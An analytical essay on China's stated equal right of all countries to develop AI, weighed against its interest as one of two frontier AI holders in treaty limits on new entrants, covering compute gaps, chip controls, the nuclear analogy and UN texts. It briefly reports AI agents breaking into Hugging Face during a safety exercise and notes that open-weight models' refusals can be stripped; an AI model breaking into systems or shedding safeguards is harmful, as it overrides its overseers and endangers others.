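# China's claim that all countries may develop AI equally, and its interest as a frontier AI holder

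## What is the conflict between China's words and its position?

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government declared that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). It condemns American chip controls as a way of holding back other countries' development. Yet China and the United States are the only countries whose companies train AI models at or near the most advanced level. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit who may train such models or how much computing power may go into training them. If such an agreement let China and the United States keep their lead but shut out most other states, China would benefit from an inequality that it tells those states to reject.

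Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today these models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model that was on the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, so a country can lose its place on the frontier if it stops improving its models. A frontier AI holder is a state whose companies can train models at or near the frontier. A new entrant is a state that does not yet train such models but might later.

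### Using, adapting and training a model

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, then adjusts them further by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of calculations, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, though it labels the Grok figure speculative.

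That much arithmetic needs a great many specialised chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, and the electricity to run them. Companies now plan data centres that draw a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives twelve months as the fastest planned construction time for one. A developer also needs data (text, code and, increasingly, practice tasks from specialist suppliers) and people who know how to keep a large training run from going wrong.

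Most countries have no prospect of assembling all this, but training a frontier model is only one thing a country may do with AI. The simplest is to use somebody else's model. Most people do that through a company's website or a paid connection. The weights then stay on the company's servers, and the company can cut off the service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and alter them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading the weights from a sharing site and running them on its own cloud servers (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai was not involved and could not have switched the model off.

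Running a large model still takes hardware. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has at least two trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill at least two terabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes about fifteen of Nvidia's H200 chips.

A country may also adapt a model by continuing to train someone else's weights on its own data, such as court judgments or text in a language the developer neglected. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training run. But CAISI warns that users of open-weight models can also remove the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

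Training a frontier model means producing its weights, and nobody learns how to do that just by having a copy of another company's weights. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that the Chinese companies that publish their weights keep their training data and training code private. A state can therefore use and adapt excellent models for years without getting much closer to making one itself.

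### Ahead of almost everyone, behind one

Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match an American model's score, with a range of four to fourteen months. The data end in December 2025.

Most later estimates, from different testers using different tasks, put the gap at about six to eight months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4, which appeared in April 2026, about eight months behind the leading American models. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of about six months. On cyber tasks alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The lowest estimate is four months,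 Epoch AI's average gap since January 2026 between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. Although Epoch AI's figure doesn't compare countries, it is relevant to the gap between China and America because CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

Claims that China has fully caught up have not held up well. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Axios's *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. By mid-September the model had fallen from third place to ninth in one widely used ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). British and American government testers had also tried it on a simulated attack on a corporate network. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*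 (2026) reported that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's estimate of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' best models, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet China Daily, gives about 3 per cent. These figures can be consistent with a lag of months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5.2, ten days later, scored 152.0, about 5 per cent higher. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored above 144.6 in April, so the small difference in score corresponded to a lag of more than seven months. The lag in months is the better guide here because it shows how long only American models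 have an ability.

China may be more than seven months behind, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to account for this.

The larger doubt concerns computing power. The same ChinaTalk article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have roughly sixteen times as much as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Epoch estimates that no Chinese model released by late October 2026 had used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. The largest Chinese runs used about 2 × 10^25, as GPT-4 did in 2023, though methods have improved since then and the same amount of computation now produces a much better model. Chinese-made chips will not close the gap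 soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese AI companies are also short of money. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan said they were held back by limited capital as well as American export controls. 80,000 Hours estimates in *China's AI runs on American chips* that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Talent is not the bottleneck, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China.

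China is only half a year behind the United States in AI despite having a sixteenth of the computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the shortage alone should put China about thirteen months behind, and that Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The remaining gap is close to the lag that Epoch measured, though the evidence on distillation is thin and the estimate relies on a few experiments. If the estimate is roughly right, China's place near the frontier depends partly on the American models ahead of it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, accordingly separate what China could do with its own chips, people and data from what it derives from the United States.

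To other countries, China's position looks enviable. Stanford counted 50 models from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin Global. France has one of the few other serious developers, Mistral, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, below the 139.3 that China's DeepSeek had reached with R1 that January. Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it.

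### Small yard, high fence

China's shortage of chips is partly the intended result of American policy. The slogan for that policy is "small yard, high fence", which means guarding a few key technologies very strictly and leaving the rest of trade alone. Analysts in Washington were using the phrase by 2018, when Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks argued for the approach in *Foreign Affairs*, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later used it to describe the government's policy. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Washington has revised the rules several times since, and has pressed allies that build such machines to restrict their own sales. Anthropic, an American AI developer with an obvious interest in the matter, says the controls protect a lead in computing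 power that democracies should keep.

Beijing calls this technology denial. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI, and to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. The complaint appeals to some outside China because the restrictions affect them too. In August 2026, Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese AI camps.

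### The nuclear precedent

An export control works without the consent of the country it restricts, whereas a nonproliferation bargain is an agreement in which most states forgo a dangerous technology in return for benefits and for promises by the states that keep it. The standard example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and contains three main promises. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. All parties may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the better equipped promise to help the others do so. The states that keep their weapons promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty recognises China and four other states as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

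International inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. Finke attributes governments' unprecedented willingness to accept these inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war was an intolerable risk.

Applied to AI, the nuclear bargain would have most states promise not to train frontier models. In return, they could use and adapt others' models, perhaps with help, and the holders of frontier models would accept some restraint of their own. The analogy is imperfect because the same AI model can help both a hospital and an attacker, whereas a power reactor is not a bomb. AI also has nothing like a test explosion to show which states are holders.

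### Four premises

With that background, the conflict can take the form of a short argument:

1. China says that all countries may develop AI on equal terms.
2. A nonproliferation bargain would require most states to forgo frontier AI.
3. China would be among the exempt states and would gain from the exemption.
4. China must therefore bend its principle or refuse the bargain.

Beijing claims that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, but the scope of "develop" is open to dispute. A bargain in which states give up frontier training would be compatible with that right if "develop" means building useful things on top of existing models, but would conflict with it if the word includes training at the frontier.

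A bargain also may not have to divide states into those allowed to develop frontier AI and those not allowed to. Finke examines a treaty between the NATO members and China that would cap the computing power in any training run, including those of states that already hold frontier AI. That looks much more equal than the NPT. But Finke recommends letting a signatory leave on four months' notice, partly to give the signatories time to stay ahead if an outsider acquires enough chips to match them, so a rule that applies to everyone can still preserve the lead some states had when it began.

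China's exemption is the most contested part. If negotiators copied the NPT and admitted as holders only states whose companies had already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, the United States would qualify and China would not, on the October estimates. American rules have used that threshold, and it also appears in China's own draft export controls of October 2026. A looser test would admit China, but an agreement that froze the present ranking would keep it in second place. China may also have a commercial reason for not wanting other countries to give up their AI ambitions. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open and cheap models are winning China users around the world and, with them, influence over technical standards. A government pursuing that strategy may not want its customers to agree to such limits.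 On the other hand, fewer frontier developers would mean fewer rivals for China and fewer places from which a terrorist group might obtain a dangerous model.

The forced choice at the end depends on what respecting a right requires. States give up some of their rights in almost every treaty, and a Chinese diplomat could argue that an equal right includes the right to waive it. That defence holds only if states consent freely. Finke expects the signatories of an AI agreement to put pressure on the states that stay out, and a waiver given under pressure from the two strongest AI powers would look rather like the fence to many of the governments Beijing has been courting.

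## What has Beijing said about every country's right to develop AI?

The Global AI Governance Initiative, a long document that China's president, Xi Jinping, put forward, makes the equal-right claim in one sentence. In the English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". In the same paragraph, Beijing objects to exclusive groups and to the disruption of supply chains through monopolies and coercive measures, and calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing AI technologies as open source.

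The Chinese original, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is milder than the English translation. Its sentences on exclusive groups and supply chains both contain the word 恶意, "maliciously", which the translators left out. So a government that withheld a dangerous model in good faith could argue that Beijing's objection did not apply to it. But Washington also says that its chip controls serve national security, so that argument only works if somebody can tell a genuine reason from a pretext. The Chinese is also milder on open source, using the verb 鼓励, "encourage", where the English has China calling for it.

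In one respect, though, the Chinese wording arguably promises more than the English. The English refers to equal rights, whereas in the Chinese "equally" modifies "develop and use", so every country has a right to develop and use AI on equal terms. Countries can have an equal right to develop AI without anyone helping them, but very few could develop it on equal terms with the United States unless somebody supplied the chips. One adverb is weak evidence, but Chinese diplomats do sometimes talk this way in English. In May 2025 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations (UN), promised to respect developing countries' rights to develop and use AI "on an equal footing" (Zhang, 2025, *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance*).

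Beijing does not name the country it is criticizing. But Sheehan (2026) points out in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that for more than three years China has presented itself as the open and cooperative partner, in implicit contrast to the United States. The phrases also fit American policy closely. At the UN, governments use "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions that lack the Security Council's approval. The exclusive groups presumably include the allies whom Washington has pressed to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and the monopolies are presumably held by the firms that make the machines and the chips.

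Beijing condemns exclusive groups and unilateral measures. Neither objection would apply to a limit on AI that every government had negotiated at the UN. A limit that China and the United States settled between themselves and then pressed on everyone else would be much harder to square with Beijing's wording, because it would come from an exclusive group of two.

### What the United Nations accepted

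China tabled a gentler text at the UN General Assembly on 25 June 2024. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists Algeria, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan among the original sponsors, but not the United States. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote six days later, as resolution 78/311. By then more than 140 countries, including the United States, had co-sponsored it, as Razdan reported in the *South China Morning Post*. ECNS (2026), a Chinese state news service, puts the number at 143.

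The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) replaces the equal right with a statement that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" to design, develop, deploy and use AI, with respect for intellectual property. The statement is in the preamble, where the Assembly gives its reasons, not among its requests to governments. The resolution also drops the 2023 paragraph's references to exclusive groups and coercive measures. Instead, the Assembly notes with concern that actions contrary to international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development, wording that each government can interpret as it likes. The resolution does not cover military AI and is not binding. Washington co-sponsored it, but probably would not have co-sponsored the 2023 paragraph.

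Despite its mild wording, the resolution gave Chinese diplomats language they could use against US restrictions. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The day it was adopted, Fu thanked the United States for its positive role and then, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, criticized a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier, saying it did not foster an inclusive business environment. The rule would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing.

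### Who owes what to whom

"Equal rights to develop and use AI" bundles together at least four claims, which put different people in debt.

Freedom from obstruction is the part of Beijing's claim that would constrain governments. It requires every government not to hinder any other's AI development, which is easy for a government with nothing to withhold, as nearly all were in 2023. The exceptions were the United States and a few allies with control over advanced chips and the machines for making them, and China had the most to gain from their restraint. The duty constrains Beijing more as Chinese companies produce more that other countries want.

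The documents in this series call on rich and capable countries to assist developing ones. Beijing said in 2023 that countries should provide this help. A year later the UN General Assembly encouraged it from developed countries and from "those developing countries in a position to do so". China counts itself a developing country, so this wording lets it give help voluntarily. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of comments on Xi's 2026 speech, thinks that self-description is becoming harder to sustain. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), a thirteen-point document from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, released at that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, instead calls on "leading countries in AI", which plainly include China, to provide joint laboratories, shared infrastructure, training programmes and datasets. But no document in the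 series entitles a developing country to any particular thing. The General Assembly wanted technology transferred only "on mutually agreed terms", so a government or company that owns the technology can always decline.

Beijing also claims that every country should have an equal voice in AI governance, which governments that write AI rules in small groups would have to honour. ECNS cites a UN assessment that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them poorer countries, took part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, told a UN meeting in September 2025 that all countries were entitled to take part in AI governance, contribute to decisions and share the results on an equal footing. He also said that developing countries deserved more of a say (Ma (2025), *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). The Initiative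 adds that decisions should rest on consensus, which would let any state, including China, hold up a rule it disliked. But an equal voice does not guarantee the freedom to develop AI, because governments with an equal say could all agree to restrict the training of frontier models.

The promise of open-source sharing is the least firm of the four. It depends mostly on companies sharing their models with the whole world, which Beijing has only ever encouraged. The UN General Assembly saw both benefits and risks in open models. In the 2025 Action Plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" and for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. It did not define "non-sensitive", so presumably the government that regulates the developer would decide. In that case, Beijing could keep its promise on open source and still withhold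 any Chinese model it chose.

### Does "develop" include training frontier models?

The Chinese Initiative uses 发展 when it states the right to develop AI. This is the general word for growth or advancement, and it also appears in "developing country" and "sustainable development". English uses "develop" for 研发 too, but 研发 means research and development, the actual making of a technology. The Initiative uses 研发 when it discusses military AI, the organisations that build AI systems, and the protection of privacy while they build them.

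A negotiator who wanted to reconcile the claim of an equal right to develop AI with limits on frontier training could cite that word choice as evidence for the narrow reading, under which building on other countries' models is enough to satisfy that right.

This reading is too convenient, but the reasons belong to the texts rather than to any suspicion about motives.

A right to develop AI would normally include developing frontier models, and Beijing made no exception for them. Beijing's complaint about American controls also makes little sense if the right covers only applications, because companies need the chips that Washington withholds to train frontier models as well as to run them. The UN resolution supports this reading too, since the General Assembly listed "development" as a stage in the life of an AI system, between design and evaluation, and wanted equal opportunities at that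 stage.

China's offers of help are much narrower than the right to develop AI that it says every country has. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) sets out five campaigns, for public services, scientific research, industry, culture and the training of skilled people. All five concern using AI or teaching people to use it, and none involves helping a country train its own large model. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech opening the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 training places, regional centres for AI applications and a weather-warning system. The Action Plan comes closest to offering more, with support for countries "in developing AI technologies and services in line with their national conditions", but support tied to national conditions may not amount to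 much for a country with an unreliable electricity grid.

Some recipient governments want more than AI applications. Thailand's prime minister said at the Shanghai conference that emerging economies must become "active contributors to the AI future", according to ECNS. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, an African research organisation, says in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* that a country can have access to AI and still hold the lowest-value position in the AI economy.

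So the right, as Beijing worded it, probably covers frontier training, and Beijing doesn't tell other countries to stay away from the frontier in any of these texts. But the help it offers them stops well short of frontier training.

### Limits in the same texts

Beijing also supports limits on how AI is used. In the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on countries to work together against misuse by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. This is in tension with the Initiative's encouragement of open source a paragraph later, because anyone can download an open-weight model. A government that took the clause on terrorists seriously might have to block the open release of a sufficiently dangerous model.

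Beijing also supported testing AI by level of risk and managing the higher levels more strictly. If the top level were defined by a threshold of training compute or a score on a test of dangerous abilities, the strictest rules would apply today to a handful of American and Chinese companies, and later to any new entrant that reached it. The Initiative contains no such threshold, and Beijing did not say who would do the testing.

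Other passages require that AI always remain under human control and that people be able to review, monitor and trace it. An inspector could cite these requirements to support an inspection. But Beijing also asked for full respect for differences in countries' policies and practices, which a government could cite to keep inspectors out of its data centres.

In both languages, Beijing supports *discussions* within the UN about setting up an international institution, which is weaker than supporting the institution itself. By 2025 the UN had agreed to create two bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on its governance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs backed both in the Action Plan, but neither is a regulator. A nonproliferation bargain would need somebody to check compliance, and Beijing has not yet said in these texts who that should be.

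### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The wording changed as Beijing issued more documents, though some of the differences exist because a speech to heads of government serves a different purpose from a plan for industry.

| Text | Right to develop AI | What Beijing or the UN objects to | Open source | Safety and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Equal rights to develop and use | Exclusive groups, technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures | Encouragement | AI always under human control |
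| UN General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Equal opportunities | Actions contrary to international law | Benefits and risks | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | No mention | Technology barriers | Open flow of non-sensitive resources | Risk assessment, traceability, emergency response |
| AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, September 2025 | No mention | No mention | No mention | Security alongside development |
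| Ma's UN remarks, September 2025 | Right to AI development | Overstretched national security, hegemony | No mention | No mention |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | No mention | Overstretched national security, one country's security above others' | Encouragement | Human control, measures against loss of control |

Beijing was concerned about control from the start. Sheehan believes the standard formula about human control first appeared in ethical norms that an expert committee of China's science ministry published in 2021. In July 2024 the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) paired the promotion of AI with safety, reliability and controllability. The subject was more prominent by 2026, when Xi made risk the second of his four points and returned to it near the end of the speech.

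The Chinese of that later passage is stronger than the official English. In Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. In the English, AI's speed is only background. Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Nine days earlier, Xi had called the technology an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" in a speech to Chinese scientists. In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), Trivium China interpreted that remark as a hardening of his tone.

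It is unclear how far this reflects the worries of Western AI safety researchers. Sheehan cautions that "loss of control" in Chinese policy can also mean an industrial system going wrong, and that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with forbidden content. In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gives a plausible reason for the change. Officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but it is less distant now that those models are approaching the frontier.

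Security concerns did not stop Xi from encouraging open source, but Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed, given that open models are China's best selling point abroad. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces Xi's phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 national plan that predates large language models. He concludes that the government has not decided how to balance openness against control. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but so far it has judged the risk of allowing publication acceptable.

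The objections changed as well. Ma and Xi both complained about overstretching the idea of national security, a different complaint from the one about exclusive groups and coercive measures. Objecting to overstretch implies that national security is sometimes a good reason for restrictions. The wording therefore leaves room for China's own restrictions, though whether the speechwriters intended this is a guess.

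Xi did not mention the equal right in his speech, but Beijing has not withdrawn it. In November 2025, China (2025) resubmitted the whole Initiative as its contribution to a UN panel on science and technology. Xi spoke instead of the need to avoid a "new historical injustice" (新的历史不公) in AI, a phrase he did not define, and urged countries to help the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, build up their abilities. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told CNA that he almost always means the digital divide when he addresses those countries. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, took the phrase as a reference to China's own history, since the official account blames the country's weakness in the nineteenth century partly on missing earlier industrial revolutions.

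Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told CNA that inequality becomes injustice when a technology creates "perennial champions and perennial losers". This standard concerns where countries end up rather than what they have a right to do. By that standard, Beijing would find it hard to defend a treaty that permanently kept most countries out of frontier AI, even if they had all signed it. A temporary limit, or one that came with generous access to other countries' models, might meet the standard.

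### Sincere doctrine or weapon against American controls?

Chinese scholars tend to present Beijing's position as a doctrine of development. In ECNS, Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi of Shanghai International Studies University argue that China, the world's second AI power, could easily have treated its lead as the start of a monopoly but is doing the opposite. They say safety must not become a pretext for cutting countries off. Jiang (2026), in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, calls for AI to be a public resource for common development, not a tool of competition and monopoly for a few states. Zhang (2024), in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路*, goes further and claims that China's approach surpasses a Western one that puts the West's own development and absolute security first.

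Foreign observers more often see a move against the United States. According to Bloomberg (2024), the UN resolution mattered mainly for the technology rivalry, in which each side was trying to write the rules and portray the other as destabilising. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes Xi's Shanghai speech as AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance. Schaefer, in the DigiChina collection, sees a once-in-a-generation chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology, and regards the new Shanghai-based organisation, WAICO, as a way to push them towards it.

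The wording somewhat favours the second group. Beijing uses its firmest language about obstruction, where the United States is the main offender, and its softest about open source and technology transfer, where Chinese companies would have to give something up. Hao and Liu's argument about the forgone monopoly is also weaker than it sounds, because a company in second place often gains by giving its product away. Webster says open models bring China goodwill, publicity for its start-ups, possible customers for its cloud services and downward pressure on American leaders' prices.

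But rivalry doesn't fully explain the equal-right claim. If it did, Beijing would probably not have made its first UN resolution on AI so mild that Washington co-sponsored it. The fear of missing a technological revolution is also much older than the chip controls. Chen sees benefits for both developing countries and China. He expects those countries to welcome China's training places, and he told CNA that China offers them partly because the trainees will go on to use Chinese models.

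Beijing's actions when the principle is inconvenient are a better test of its sincerity. Costigan suggests the case of Taiwan, which is building its own language model to rely less on Chinese ones, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. The example is not quite fair, because Beijing does not regard Taiwan as a country and so would say the right doesn't apply. Xi's remarks to his own officials are more useful evidence. In April 2025 he stressed to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, the importance of achieving superiority in AI and the need for better Chinese chips and software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. A government can seek superiority and still respect other countries' right to compete with it. But if Beijing helped close the frontier to them to keep that superiority, it would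 have to abandon most of what it has said since 2023.

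## Does China share the American interest in limiting new entrants?

Beijing would have reason to abandon its doctrine only if closing the frontier served China's interests. That depends on what a government means by limiting new entrants, because the phrase covers three aims that need different tools and would harm China's interests to different degrees.

### Three aims

The narrowest aim is to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Governments can require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, check who their customers are, and protect model weights from theft. They can also ban publishing the weights of a model that would help someone build a biological weapon. None of these measures stops another state from buying access to such a model or training its own.

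A government may also want to keep other states from getting the weights of advanced models. It would then have to require export licences and guard against foreign spies, as well as ban open release. A state without the weights could still pay to use the model or try to train a rival model.

The most ambitious aim is to keep other states from training frontier AI at all. A government could try to do this by controlling chips and data centres, or by negotiating a treaty in which states promise not to train above some limit and let inspectors check. This aim is the hardest to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI.

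In practice the aims overlap, especially for open-weight models, because a ministry in New Delhi and a gang of extortionists can download the same file. If Beijing tried to keep weights from the gang by stopping a company from publishing them, the ministry would lose access too, unless Beijing handed them over privately. Chip controls can hold back a state that wants to train a model, but they do much less to stop a gang from running one, since about fifteen Nvidia chips are enough to load even Kimi K3.

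### The countries that might come next

Few countries besides the United States and China could hope to gather the money, electricity, engineers and chips needed to train frontier models. The plausible new entrants are India, Japan, South Korea, France and the richer Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. How much each would worry Beijing depends on its disputes with China and on how much its own frontier model would add to the AI it can already get from the United States.

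India would probably worry Beijing most. It has nuclear weapons, a huge supply of engineers and a disputed border with China, where soldiers from both sides died in 2020. It is not an American treaty ally, so it cannot be sure of access to American frontier AI, and Beijing could not count on Washington to restrain it. But India is short of chips and capital, so this is a longer-term concern.

Japan and South Korea are richer. Japan makes much of the machinery and materials that chipmakers use, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Japan also disputes islands with China in the East China Sea and lies close to Taiwan. But both countries host American troops and can already buy American models, so Chinese military planners have to account for American AI in the region anyway. A Japanese model of the same quality would not change their problem much.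 A domestic model would matter more if Japan or South Korea fell out with the United States and had to defend itself alone.

France would worry Beijing least. It has no territorial quarrel with China, and French governments have long wanted to depend less on American technology. Beijing might even welcome a French frontier developer that took customers from OpenAI.

The Gulf states have money and cheap energy but import their chips and many of their engineers. Beijing has no obvious reason to fear an Emirati model. It has more reason to care about whom the Gulf's data centres serve, because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Trump administration announced restrictions meant to stop these companies from reaching advanced American chips that way. A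 Gulf state that could ignore Washington on those restrictions would be useful to China.

Washington's list of worrying countries would be different, starting with Russia, Iran and North Korea, which are far from the frontier and on fairly good terms with Beijing. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world. It exempted a group of close partners that included Japan, South Korea and France, but not India or the Gulf states. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The rule was probably the closest either Washington or Beijing has come to limiting frontier training across most of the world, and it would not have limited Japan or South Korea. India is the only plausible entrant that both governments might have wanted to hold back.

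A general treaty might overcome this mismatch. If it bound every state except the United States and China, Washington itself would have to restrain Japan and South Korea, much as it pressed Seoul to give up a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s. Beijing could never get Japan to accept such restraint by asking it directly. But Washington would have to want such a treaty, and under Trump it has shown no sign of wanting one.

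### Why China might want few rivals

The two governments agree most openly about misuse. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs when they agreed to hold talks in May 2026. Beijing had already called for cooperation against such groups in the 2023 Initiative. A criminal who downloads a Chinese model can use it to attack a hospital in China as easily as one in the United States.

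The two governments agree less about where the danger comes from. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, from Reuters). Chinese officials could reply that American models were involved in the summer's most notorious incident, in which nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, as VOA noted in a report on the two governments' plans for a hotline.

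China has a reason to keep models from criminals, who could misuse them. Its reasons for keeping other states out of frontier AI have more to do with its own position. One is fear of a better-armed India or Japan. Another is competition for revenue, because Chinese developers are short of capital and sell cheap models in the same markets where an Indian or French developer would look for its first customers.

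China's rank may matter as much. Bessent calls China and the United States the "two AI superpowers", and Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they had been exploring how to get along "as two major countries". As one of two frontier AI holders, China can deal with Washington directly and on roughly equal terms, a position it would have to share with several American allies if there were seven holders.

Fewer holders would also make an agreement between them easier to check. If every holder inspected every other, two holders would need one bilateral inspection arrangement and seven would need 21. A joint inspectorate would avoid most of that duplication, but it would still have to inspect data centres in all seven countries. If China and the United States agreed to slow down, each additional developer that carried on would make the agreement less valuable to both.

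Of these arguments, Chinese officials openly make only the one about misuse. The others are inferences from China's position, and officials could hardly make them in public while warning developing countries about technological monopolies.

### Why China might want the frontier left open

China is the country Washington has tried hardest to keep from catching up. American officials restrict its access to chips and object to Chinese companies copying what American models can do. The Los Angeles Times reported that in April 2026 the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. Three American security agencies issued a similar warning in September. China's Commerce Ministry answered that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly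 of the AI industry", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If Beijing accepted that leading states may withhold models and chips from the states behind them, it would give Washington a justification for policies that Beijing has condemned for four years.

A ban on newcomers would also not help China move up from second place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. If China does believe this, it has little reason to freeze the current ranking.

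Whether China shares this interest depends largely on the kind of limit. If the rule barred only newcomers, American companies could keep using their far larger stock of computing power to stay ahead. If it capped every training run at the same size, some of that stock would lose its value. American companies could still use it for experiments and for serving customers, but China would have a better chance of catching up. Presumably, then, Beijing would prefer a cap for everyone and Washington would prefer a ban on newcomers.

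China might also trade its cooperation for concessions. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says that it is behind, asks for concessions on that ground and gets them. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its talks with the Obama administration on cybersecurity, both of which produced terms that Washington came to regret. In talks on AI, the obvious concession to ask for would be chips. On this view, a deal on new entrants would still be possible despite China's lag, but the United States would have to concede more to get it.

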